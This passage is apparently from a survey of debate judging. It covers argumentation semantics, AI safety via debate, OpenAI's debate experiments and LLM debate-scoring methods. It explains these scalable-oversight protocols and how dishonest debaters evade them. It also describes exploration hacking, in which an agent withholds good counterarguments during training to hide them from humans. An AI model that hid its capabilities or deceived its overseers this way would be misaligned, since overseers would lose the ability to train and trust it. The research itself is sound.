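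The answer for a set of arguments can differ from the answer for a single claim. For example, the set containing the scam argument and the fake-code argument is the grounded extension in the last two rows of Tom's table, but not in the first two. Whether anyone argues that the delivery failed makes no difference to this set, though it could change the label of the scam argument considered alone.

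Xiong and Zhang also call a decision *strongly relevant* if the set can't reach the desired status without it. Including the fake-code argument is strongly relevant here, because the set can't be the grounded extension otherwise. By contrast, Tom's single claim can become stably IN in two ways, so neither way is necessary.

Questions about a given set of arguments are often easier to answer. Xiong and Zhang found fast methods for deciding relevance under admissible, stable and complete semantics. Deciding relevance is harder under grounded semantics because the judge must be able to build the set up from unattacked arguments. Xiong and Zhang show that this problem is in NP but leave its exact complexity open. Strong relevance can be decided quickly even under grounded semantics.

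### A verdict when time runs out

The police test concerns an inquiry in which the program can keep collecting information. Mailly and Rossit apply stability to negotiation, where an agent that can no longer get its preferred offer accepted can switch to another offer. Using the test on a debate that has run out of time is an inference from this work, but the definitions apply directly.

In the bus debate, the affirmative's unread report on routes can be treated as an uncertain argument. The plan is OUT without the report and IN with it, so the verdict against the plan is not stable, and the report is the missing argument that could change it.

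Suppose instead that the affirmative also left the objection about walking unanswered, and that nobody can suggest an answer to it. The plan is now OUT with or without the report, so the verdict is stable. Time ran out in both debates, but the missing argument could have changed the result only in the first. Grounded semantics does not distinguish the two debates, because it labels the plan OUT in both.

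The test could also separate two kinds of tie. If there is nothing to add to the two arguments about Nixon, both are undecided in the only completion, and more turns would not break the tie. If someone might still argue that Nixon had abandoned Quaker beliefs, another turn could break it.

One far-fetched reply on the list can make a verdict unstable just as a strong one can, because stability doesn't measure how likely a change is. Odekerken suggests ranking relevant items by probability or by data from earlier conversations, but leaves this to future work.

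### Who writes the list?

The main obstacle is that the test needs a list of the arguments that might still be made. The police know in advance which facts they want to ask about. Mailly and Rossit likewise assume a finite "argumentation universe" that contains every possible argument and attack. An open debate has no such list, because a debater can always raise a new fact or question a premise nobody had thought to doubt.

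The choice of list can determine whether a verdict is stable. If the list is empty, the only completion is the transcript itself, so every verdict is stable. If it contains every conceivable objection, almost no verdict is stable.

Even the police found the list of counterarguments difficult to write, although experts could state the rules for fraud fairly easily. For example, the police normally expect a fraud victim to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before filing a complaint. When they extended the system to attempted fraud, where the buyer sees through the trick and does not pay, they had trouble deciding whether a short wait should still count against the complaint.

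If the judge asked both debaters for the arguments they had no turn to make, the list would include the bus report. But the losing side would want to submit as many arguments as possible, since a single one that changed the label would make the verdict look unstable. The judge could require each argument in full, with its reasons and evidence, but the debaters would then need much of the extra time they didn't get under the limit.

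## OpenAI's debate experiments and objections nobody contests

The original proposal for AI debate relies on the debaters to find the possible arguments, so it does not need a list of them like the one the police use. If a good reply exists, a strong opponent who wants to win should find it.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI agents through debate. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning. After training, the agents can answer questions without debating. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues think researchers have to test in each setting.

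Unlike students at a tournament, the agents choose which answer to defend and may choose the same one, so the rules never force an agent to lie.

### A holiday in Alaska

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday:

| Statement | Who is ahead |
|---|---|
| Alice: Alaska | Alice |
| Bob: Bali | Bob, because Bali sounds warmer |
| Alice: Your passport won't arrive in time for Bali | Alice |
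| Bob: An expedited passport takes only two weeks | Bob |

The lead changes with every statement, as it did in the argument about Ralph's fishing trip. In the example, the agent that speaks last does not automatically win, because the debate continues until one agent resigns, believing that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is not a reason to end the debate. After the second statement, the judge might feel sure about Bali only because they had forgotten about the passport.

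Resignation resembles the police test for stability, but the losing agent, rather than a list, determines whether anything could still change the result. Resignation doesn't help if the debate reaches its limit on statements first. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the judge is still changing sides at the end, debate is not working.

An agent also has to stick to its line of argument. If Alice had responded to the suggestion of Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have lost for abandoning Alaska. Olga, who dropped her point about newspapers and attacked Paul's car on other grounds, would have risked losing under this rule.

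Commitment also makes it harder to filibuster. Suppose Alice says that the first mistake in a very long proof is in Lemma 23.8. If Bob shows that the lemma follows from earlier results, she can't then dispute those results one by one, because she has already implied that they are correct.

Another rule reverses the convention about dropped arguments. A debater who exposes a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments has done enough, even if the opponent made several others. In the bus debate, the affirmative answered two of the three objections before running out of time. A policy debate judge would penalize the affirmative for leaving the third unanswered, whereas Irving and colleagues would penalize the negative for the two flawed objections. Their rule keeps debates short, because neither side has to respond to every argument, and it makes adding weak arguments to a case risky.

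They expect that some judges will find this unintuitive. It also works poorly when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence. For such cases, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater overstated that confidence.

### More rounds, harder questions

The number of statements also limits which questions a debate can settle. To show this, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program, H, and assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

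Let *q* be the question. If Alice makes one statement *x* and Bob replies with *y*, the judge computes H(*q*, *x*, *y*). Alice can win if some choice of *x* leaves Bob without a winning reply, which in symbols is ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula:

| Statements | Formula | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(*q*) | P, which a fast program can answer alone |
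| 1 | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP, where a fast program can check a proposed solution |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number *n* | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … H(*q*, *x*₀, …) | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … H(*q*, *x*₀, …) | PSPACE |

The theorem covers the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

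For example, suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes up to a million. Bob asks her to split it into a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob points to a wrong half and Alice splits it again. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If the rules stopped them after three splits, they would still be arguing about 125,000 numbers. Bob would know that Alice was wrong but couldn't show it to a judge who can check only one number.

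An agent can also argue that a question is too hard to settle within the debate's limit, but it has to prove this. Suppose the agents are debating who would win a long board game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves are not enough, then plays to delay the end while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins in time, he has refuted her. Otherwise, the judge should accept her plea of ignorance as a third verdict.

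Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. Real debaters have limited computing power, and human judges make mistakes.

### Does it help to speak second?

The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment on speaking order. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a program that saw nothing else. One agent had to be honest and the other to lie. In one version, the liar named a false digit in advance and stuck to it. In the other, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

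| How often the honest agent won | Honest agent first | Honest agent second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, liar committed | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 pixels, liar committed | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 pixels, liar not committed | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 6 pixels, liar not committed | 67.4% | 81.5% |

The honest agent did better every time when it went second. The second player in this game also moves last, so the experiment can't separate the advantage of going second from that of having the last word. The order of play made a difference of about 3 percentage points when the liar had to commit to its claim in advance, compared with 14 to 17 points otherwise. Requiring this commitment may therefore reduce the advantage of the last word more than changing who gets it would.

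The evidence is limited because a pixel can't be false or rebutted. For debates in words, Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies if speaking order turns out to matter. The agents could speak simultaneously or debate each question twice with the order swapped, or one side could get a handicap, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points.

### Why free text failed

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried the game with people as debaters. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes what went wrong and the rules the team developed in response. One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a tricky physics question, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. In one question, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to say what happens to the water level when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to be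 right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. This format did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, or answer a different one, and steer the discussion away from the weak part of their case. In one debate the honest debater asked whether a result would still hold if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then added a new question to regain control of the conversation.

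Judges struggled to keep track of which objections debaters had answered. An argument graph might make this worse. If a judge drew every reply as an attack, even an evasive reply would get an arrow, and the honest debater's question would look answered.

Ambiguous words caused similar trouble. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. An increase would make the water spill if the term included the air, but in that case displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning was convenient.

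To prevent this, the team added a form of cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, when the opponent did not yet know which answer would be useful, and can show the judge the reply. An opponent who refuses to say whether a statement is true should not be able to rely on it later. Human debaters could not be copied, so the team had to imitate the copies, for example by keeping a teammate out of the room.

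The team made moves simultaneous for other reasons. It worried that speaking first or last gave an advantage, and about an imbalance between attack and defence familiar from policy debate. It had also noticed that the debater who chose how to break down a problem gained control of the discussion. A dishonest debater could set up a misleading framework and, within it, use only true statements to reach the wrong answer. If the honest debater spent the debate attacking that framework, the judge might never see a better one. The new rules therefore have both sides present their cases simultaneously, then simultaneously criticise each other's.

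### Cede or challenge

A round under these rules goes as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other an objection to it. Each simultaneously gives two to four supporting claims, within 250 characters.
2. Each simultaneously objects to parts of the other's argument, again within 250 characters in total.
3. For every objection, the debater on the receiving end either cedes it or challenges it. A ceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument.
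4. If there are any challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. The process stops when nobody challenges an objection or the debate reaches its depth limit, which caps the number of rounds. The judge then decides mainly on the narrow dispute in the last round.

Suppose a dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, and an honest debater objects that there are eight. The dishonest debater counts five primes up to 10, but the honest debater says there are only four. In the next round, the dishonest debater says that two of the five lie between 5 and 10. The dispute is now only about that interval, and the judge can see that 7 is the only prime in it.

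Ceding resembles an admission in civil pleadings, since the debater gives up one point and can still win on the rest. Challenging an objection is much riskier, because the debater stakes the entire debate on it. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest side choose which challenged objection to pursue.

If the debate ends because nobody challenged an objection, Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that a debate about any ceded objection would more likely than not have led the judge to accept it, and that there are no obvious good objections to the claims nobody criticised.

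The judge receives these instructions only if the debate could have continued. At the depth limit, debaters can no longer cede or challenge, so the judge is not told to infer anything from the missing responses. The rules therefore partly distinguish a debater who declined to reply from one who had no turn left, a distinction that grounded semantics misses. But they don't account for the character limit. A debater who uses all 250 characters on one serious objection may have good objections to other claims, but the judge would still assume there were none.

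Barnes and colleagues are "pretty sure" that their instruction about ceded objections is wrong. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning when the other side raises a bad objection. If she challenges it, the judge decides the debate on that objection alone, and she has an 85% chance of winning. If she cedes it, her chance falls only to 88%. She should therefore cede, even though a judge who heard the objection debated would reject it 85% of the time.

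The judge can't easily correct for this. If the judge treats ceded objections more harshly, debaters have more reason to challenge them, which changes what ceding an objection means. The 2026 proposal *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tries to avoid the adversarial incentive.

 This protocol encourages both parties to acknowledge the valid parts of opposing arguments and to narrow their disagreement until they reach the crux.

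### What a missing objection is worth

The judge assumes that a debater's argument is correct if the other debater can't show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues state this default explicitly, and it underlies all these rules. The judge also assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so anything both accept must be true.

These assumptions are useful for training. If the judge usually prefers an honest debater to a dishonest one, whatever the dishonest one tries, then honesty is the best strategy and training should encourage it. That argument holds however the judge treats two dishonest debaters. But for someone judging a single transcript, it matters a lot whether both debaters might be wrong or unable to find the flaw.

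Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much an unrebutted claim should gain. Let π be the judge's belief in the claim beforehand, *t* the chance that it goes unrebutted if it is true, and *f* the chance that it goes unrebutted if it is false. After hearing no rebuttal, the judge's belief should be

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

With even odds beforehand, so that π is 0.5, this gives:

| Unrebutted if true | Unrebutted if false | Belief after no rebuttal | Belief after a rebuttal |
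|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 100%, as no turn was left | 100%, as no turn was left | 50% | – |

The first row describes an opponent who catches most false claims, and the second an opponent who misses most of them. A missing rebuttal looks the same in both transcripts, but it should hardly change the judge's belief when the opponent is the weaker one. A rebuttal from that opponent is still strong evidence against a claim, because the opponent seldom attacks true claims.

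If the judge doesn't know whether the opponent had a chance to reply, the result lies in between. Suppose the opponent in the first row had a 50% chance of having no turn left, whether or not the claim was true. The chance of no rebuttal is then 97.5% for a true claim and 60% for a false one, so the judge's belief in the claim should rise to only 62%.

A missing reply can even count against a claim. Debaters short of time tend to answer the points that threaten them most. If they leave 60% of true claims unrebutted but 90% of false ones, because the false ones seem too weak to need an answer, a judge who gave a claim a 50% chance of being true should lower that to 40% when it goes unrebutted.

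The probability that an unanswered claim is true also depends on how likely it was before the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* accounts for judges' prior beliefs to measure what the debate itself added. If a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, silence from the stronger opponent raises that to about 35%. The claim is still probably false, but grounded semantics would label it IN.

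Accepting a claim because nobody refuted it is an *argument from ignorance*, which logic textbooks usually list as a fallacy. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir trace that view to John Locke and point out that scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), Oaksford and Hahn argue that some arguments of this kind are legitimate, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. On this view, whether the lack of a rebuttal is a good reason to accept a claim depends on how likely a rebuttal would have been if the claim were false.

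In the OpenAI researchers' informal game with photographs, a debater's silence is a good reason to accept the opponent's claim. Two people see a picture of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the picture. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win at once by revealing it. Irving and colleagues therefore treat his failure to do so as an admission. Because Bob can see the whole picture and prove Alice wrong, *f*, the chance that a false claim goes unanswered, is close to zero. The default of accepting unanswered claims is known to fail when arguments are too large for either side to check, and *f* can then be close to one.

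Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, use a similar approach to question how far legal burdens of proof should apply outside court. A court has to make a practical decision, so it needs a threshold such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a critical discussion, people often aim only to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, and it may not matter whether that belief passes a particular threshold.

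In AI debate, a judge who must pick a winner needs a threshold, but a user who wants to know whether an answer is true needs a degree of belief. Beliefs of 54% and 83% are both above 50%, so a user told only who won couldn't tell them apart.

### One side writes everything out

Later protocols change what each side must do, partly to make a missing objection more informative. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a protocol in which one debater must write out every step of an argument. The other debater may name one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

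Suppose the first debater is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study, estimating that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the second debater objects, human raters look at the study. The first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the second wins. Since a bad objection loses the debate, the second debater can't keep asking questions, as Olga could, in the hope that one will go unanswered.

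If the second debater never objects, the first debater's answer stands, as under the OpenAI rules. Once the system is in use, no human checks the answer, and users trust it unless the second debater points to a flaw. The second debater's task is easier than under the OpenAI rules because it can go through the argument step by step, with little more computation than solving the problem would take. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater then has the advantage even over a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. However, someone must be able to write the whole argument in steps a human could check.

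In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of such a debate the judge needs to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob either accepts the computation or points to one step. For a computation with *s* elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million steps. Changing who starts changes this by at most one bit. These results assume all-powerful debaters, so they don't indicate how often a real debater in Bob's role would accept a computation with a mistake.

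### Nobody finds the flaw, and the prover loses

*Prover-estimator debate* changes the default itself. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice is the prover and argues for an answer. Bob is the estimator, and his only job is to assign probabilities:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
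2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. Alice gains on average if these show that she was right about the direction of his error, and loses if they show the opposite.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process with Bob's estimate for it.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates.

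Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to pick one of the ten, and he would miss the false one 90% of the time. Under the newer rules, he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has to choose one where his estimate is badly wrong, but she will probably choose a true one, for which he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she tries the same trick again inside that subclaim, he will be off by about one point, so she earns almost nothing even though Bob never found the flaw.

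Alice now has to find a mistake, a job that used to be Bob's, and she loses if neither of them can find one. In the grounded argument game, the opponent needs at least a counterargument to cast doubt on a claim, but Bob can do it by giving a number, and Alice then has to show what is wrong with that number.

This also defeats some correct arguments. If a conclusion needs a hundred subclaims to be true, slight doubt about each is enough to undermine it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be *stable*. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed limit. ρ is 4 for a conclusion decided by a majority of studies when two thirds of the studies support it, and 100 for one that needs all of a hundred subclaims to be true. An honest prover who can find only unstable arguments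 will lose despite being right. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, applies the protocol to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues note that in classic debate, a debater who can't identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses. They say prover-estimator debate gives no answer to unstable questions, so it is safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones.

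Their argument depends on good human judgement in the final round and debaters who have learned to play well. It also depends on ruling out *exploration hacking*, in which an agent avoids certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For instance, it might avoid good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them. A debater could then leave out a reply that it is able to give and has plenty of time to give. One proposed check is to keep training Bob while Alice stays the same. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees.

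### An opponent who only takes samples

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. Bob first checks whether the claim depends too heavily on a few of them. If it does, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues from there until it reaches a subclaim that a human can judge. Bob can carry out this duty without finding a flaw or estimating how likely any claim is to be true.

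Suppose Alice claims that most published papers support a statistical assumption, and counts two thirds of them as support. If at most half actually do, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching a false statement if he checks one of her counted papers at random.

In general, if each step has sensitivity at most ρ and the debate has *d* levels, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and break the question down within the limit never loses. Bob's failure to catch Alice is therefore evidence of a known strength, which it was not under the OpenAI rules.

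With even odds beforehand and ρ = 4, the figures are:

| Levels | Runs Alice has survived | Judge's belief in her claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 57% |
| 1 | 10 | 95% |
| 3 | 10 | 54% |
| 3 | 187 | 95% |

Surviving one debate means little, and deeper debates must be run many more times. Li and colleagues prove that this number of runs is unavoidable, up to a constant factor, for any protocol of this kind that can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Their guarantee holds for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average. Under their protocol, honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other side does.

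All of this depends on Bob following the procedure and on the humans judging the final subclaims correctly. The procedure also places a heavy burden on Alice at the start. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake could overturn the majority, so she loses before anyone reads a paper. This happens even if she counted correctly, so her loss is not evidence that she miscounted.

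## Debates between language models scored by formal semantics

Some systems use a formula to judge debates. Language models write the arguments, and the formula calculates the strength of the main claim from all the arguments for and against it. These formulas belong to *numerical semantics*, which give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of a label such as IN or OUT.

The graph has two kinds of arrow, attack and support, and every argument starts with a base score. Several of the systems use a semantics called DF-QuAD, which *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets out step by step. The calculation starts with the last replies and works back to the claim. For each argument, it combines the strengths of the attackers, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, into a single attacking force:

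*v*⁻ = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

The supporters' strengths give a supporting force *v*⁺ in the same way, and a side with no arguments has a force of 0. If τ is the argument's base score, its final strength is

- τ(1 − (*v*⁻ − *v*⁺)) if the attacking force is greater,
- τ + (1 − τ)(*v*⁺ − *v*⁻) if the supporting force is greater,
- τ if the two are equal.

An argument with no attackers and no supporters keeps its base score, whereas grounded semantics would accept it outright. Somebody has to choose that score, which serves as the default when no one responds to the argument.

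With every base score at 0.5, the results are:

| Arguments in the graph | DF-QuAD strength of the claim | Grounded label |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.5 | IN |
| One unanswered attack | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 | OUT |
| One attack, which has an unanswered reply | 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 | IN |
| Three unanswered attacks | 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.0625 | OUT |

Under grounded semantics, one unanswered attack defeats a claim as fully as three do, while under DF-QuAD three weaken it much more than one. A reply to an attack removes it completely under grounded semantics, but under DF-QuAD the reply here only halves the attack's strength, so the claim stays weaker than if nobody had objected.

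In the argument about Ralph's fishing trip, the claim's strengths after one to five moves are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and about 0.344. Each move changes the strength half as much as the one before, so the final move matters less as the debate gets longer. But these systems usually have to give a yes or no. *MArgE* (2025) states the usual rule, which counts a claim as true if its strength is at least 0.5. By that rule, the claim about Ralph's trip is rejected from the second move onwards, whoever speaks last. Replies can weaken an objection, but only support can raise the claim back to 0.5 or above. If a neighbour reports seeing Ralph load his rods into the car, and that support also has a strength of 0.5, the claim's strength after three moves rises from 0.375 to 0.625.

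Under DF-QuAD, the free bus plan scores 0.14 if the affirmative runs out of time before reading its report on routes, and 0.21 if it reads the report. The plan is rejected in both cases, unless the graph also includes the affirmative's reasons for it. Under grounded semantics, reading the report would change the plan from OUT to IN.

### The base score as a burden of proof

If the claim starts at 0.5, it passes exactly when the supporting force equals or exceeds the attacking force. This resembles the preponderance standard in Carneades, except that here a tie goes to the proponent.

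If the claim starts at 0.2, it survives only if the supporting force exceeds the attacking force by at least 0.375. If it starts at 0.8, it survives unless the attacking force exceeds the supporting force by more than 0.375. A designer could therefore put a burden of persuasion on either side by changing the starting score, much as Prakken and Sartor do with the margin β.

Some of the systems described below use the base score as a neutral starting point, and others use it as an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Whately distinguished presumption from probability, but a single base score can't represent the two separately.

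The starting scores of the other arguments also affect the result. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) start each proposal at 0.5 and each argument from a speech at 0.2, because 0.2 gave reasonable results in early trials. One unanswered attack then leaves a proposal at 0.4 instead of 0.25. Other base scores had little effect on their interpretations, though they were comparing debates with summaries of them, not picking winners. They also suggest that an argument's base score could depend on how many times speakers made it, which would reward repetition if debaters knew about it.

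### Eight arguments about breath tests

A real debate shows how much one late argument can matter. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, give the graph of an online debate about whether random breath tests deter drunk driving:

| Argument | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Random tests deter drunk driving | – |
| 2. A European review found that fear of detection reduces crashes | Supports 1 |
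| 3. Many countries with random tests have seen no real fall in drunk driving | Attacks 1 |
| 4. There is little evidence that checkpoints deter anyone | Supports 3 |
| 5. US states with checkpoints had 20% fewer alcohol-related crashes | Supports 1 |
| 6. Heavy repeat drinkers don't respond to deterrence | Attacks 5 |
| 7. Canada's justice department found random checks more effective than other measures | Supports 1 |
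| 8. Police catch most drunk drivers through tip-offs and chases | Attacks 7 |

With every base score at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives argument 1 a strength of 0.531 if the debate stops after argument 7, and 0.484 if it stops after argument 8. Argument 8, a reply to one of three supporting arguments, therefore changes the verdict from true to false. A ninth argument attacking the eighth would raise the claim's strength to 0.508 and change the verdict back to true. Numerical semantics reduces the effect of late arguments, but the turn limit can still decide a close debate.

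### Can a model rank arguments without the graph?

Sanayei and colleagues tested whether language models' judgments of debates match the results of a formal semantics. They used the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and 19 short online debates averaging 13 arguments each. They removed the arrows connecting the arguments, gave the models only the numbered arguments in chronological order, and asked them to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest.

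The team computed the correct ranking with QuAD, a predecessor of DF-QuAD, and set all base scores to 0.5. When an argument has both attackers and supporters, QuAD calculates its strength with the attackers alone and with the supporters alone, then averages the two. In the breath test debate, this gives argument 1 a strength of 0.492.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. Each ran three times with each of six prompts. The table shows the average rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) with QuAD, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

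| Prompt | Online debates | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One example of a ranking | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no example | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, one example | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, three examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Without help, the models produced rankings that barely correlated with the formal one. Agreement improved when they worked through the attacks and supports first, but only to a moderate level. The models did worse on longer debates. With the best prompt, the correlation was 0.43 for the short third act and 0.33 and 0.28 for the two long acts.

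Sanayei and colleagues tested the effect of order, on Llama 3 70B only, by shuffling the arguments in five ways that respected the direction of the arrows. The graph stayed the same, so the correct ranking did too. With the best prompt, the model's correlation with that ranking fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. With the bare instruction, it fell from 0.04 to −0.14 on the online debates. The model had apparently been using the order of the conversation to identify which argument answered which.

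The length of individual arguments also affected the correlation. On the online debates, the bare instruction gave a correlation of 0.42 for the shortest quarter of the arguments, but 0.11 for the second-longest quarter. Step-by-step reasoning with three examples kept the correlation between 0.63 and 0.69 for all lengths. These figures measure agreement with QuAD, so they don't show that the models preferred short arguments.

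Llama 3.1 405B did better than the smaller Llama models. DeepSeek R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, matched the strongest of the four models on the play but did worse than all of them on the online debates. It also often broke the required output format.

A model that disagrees with QuAD may still be judging well. The formula gives every argument the same base score, so it takes no account of their content. A model that ranks a well-evidenced argument above a feeble one in the same position therefore agrees less with QuAD. Sanayei and colleagues defend the comparison by citing earlier evidence that the principles behind QuAD match how people judge arguments. The experiment is more convincing on shuffling, since any judge should be able to follow an argument whose parts arrive in a different order.

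### Models argue and a formula decides

In ArgLLM, a method from 2025, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim, then arguments for and against those, and a numerical semantics computes the result. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes an interactive version and uses the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030 as its example. The program prompts the model for its confidence in each argument and uses that as the argument's base score. Arguments in the final layer never get a reply, so the model's confidence determines how much they count. In the interactive version, a user can add an argument where the model left a gap. *MArgE* extends the method to arguments from several models.

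*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* provides the most informative test of defaults, using a method it introduces called Qnt-Arg. For each speaker in a real debate, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes an argument from that speaker's perspective. A second layer of arguments then supports or attacks the first. The model scores each argument, and separately scores how well it bears on its target. Another model, Perplexity Decider, estimates how likely the claim is to be true, and this estimate is the claim's starting score.

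The experiments cover 2,186 questions from six collections. The questions include which side of a public debate gained more audience support, whether the petitioner won at the US Supreme Court, and whether Wikipedia's editors kept an article.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask Perplexity Decider directly | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, with the claim starting at Perplexity Decider's estimate | 78.41% |
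| Qnt-Arg, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| DeepSeek decides after seeing the same graph, scores and estimate | 75.07% |
| ArgLLM, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 64.64% |

Changing the default from a neutral 0.5 to an informed estimate added 3.66 percentage points. With the estimate, using arguments scored 1.42 points higher than asking Perplexity Decider directly, but without it, using arguments scored lower. The formula also did better than a language model given the same graph, which is some reason to leave the final calculation to the formula.

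The gains came mainly when Perplexity Decider was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33.

Adding the second layer hardly changed overall accuracy, which was 78.32% with one layer and 78.41% with two. But the second layer can decide an individual debate. In a debate on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the claim that the "for" side won started with a score of 0.385. Two second-layer replies weakened arguments against the claim, which ended at 0.526. Without those replies it would have ended at 0.492, below the threshold, giving the wrong result.

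These results measure how well the methods predict who won, not who was right. An audience may favor a good speaker whose case is bad, and a method that predicts the audience's choice will pick the same speaker. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often Qnt-Arg would pick the side that is right in an AI debate.

A companion method, Qlt-Arg, uses grounded semantics to check facts against retrieved evidence. When two pieces of evidence contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. If they are equally credible, neither attacks the other, and grounded semantics can accept both. If they attacked each other, as in the Nixon diamond, both would be left undecided, which seems a better description of an unresolved conflict. Attacks were also rare. With ten pieces of evidence per question, grounded semantics accepted all ten in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the collection,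 so the labels usually gave the final model no useful information.

*Rashomon Memory* (2026) also uses the grounded extension, to choose among several language-model perspectives on the same stored events. In its example, a risk-management perspective attacks a financial-planning one. Nothing attacks the risk-management perspective, so it is "trivially acceptable" and the system uses it alone. If all the perspectives attack one another, the extension is empty. The system has a separate mode for this, so it doesn't have to choose a winner.

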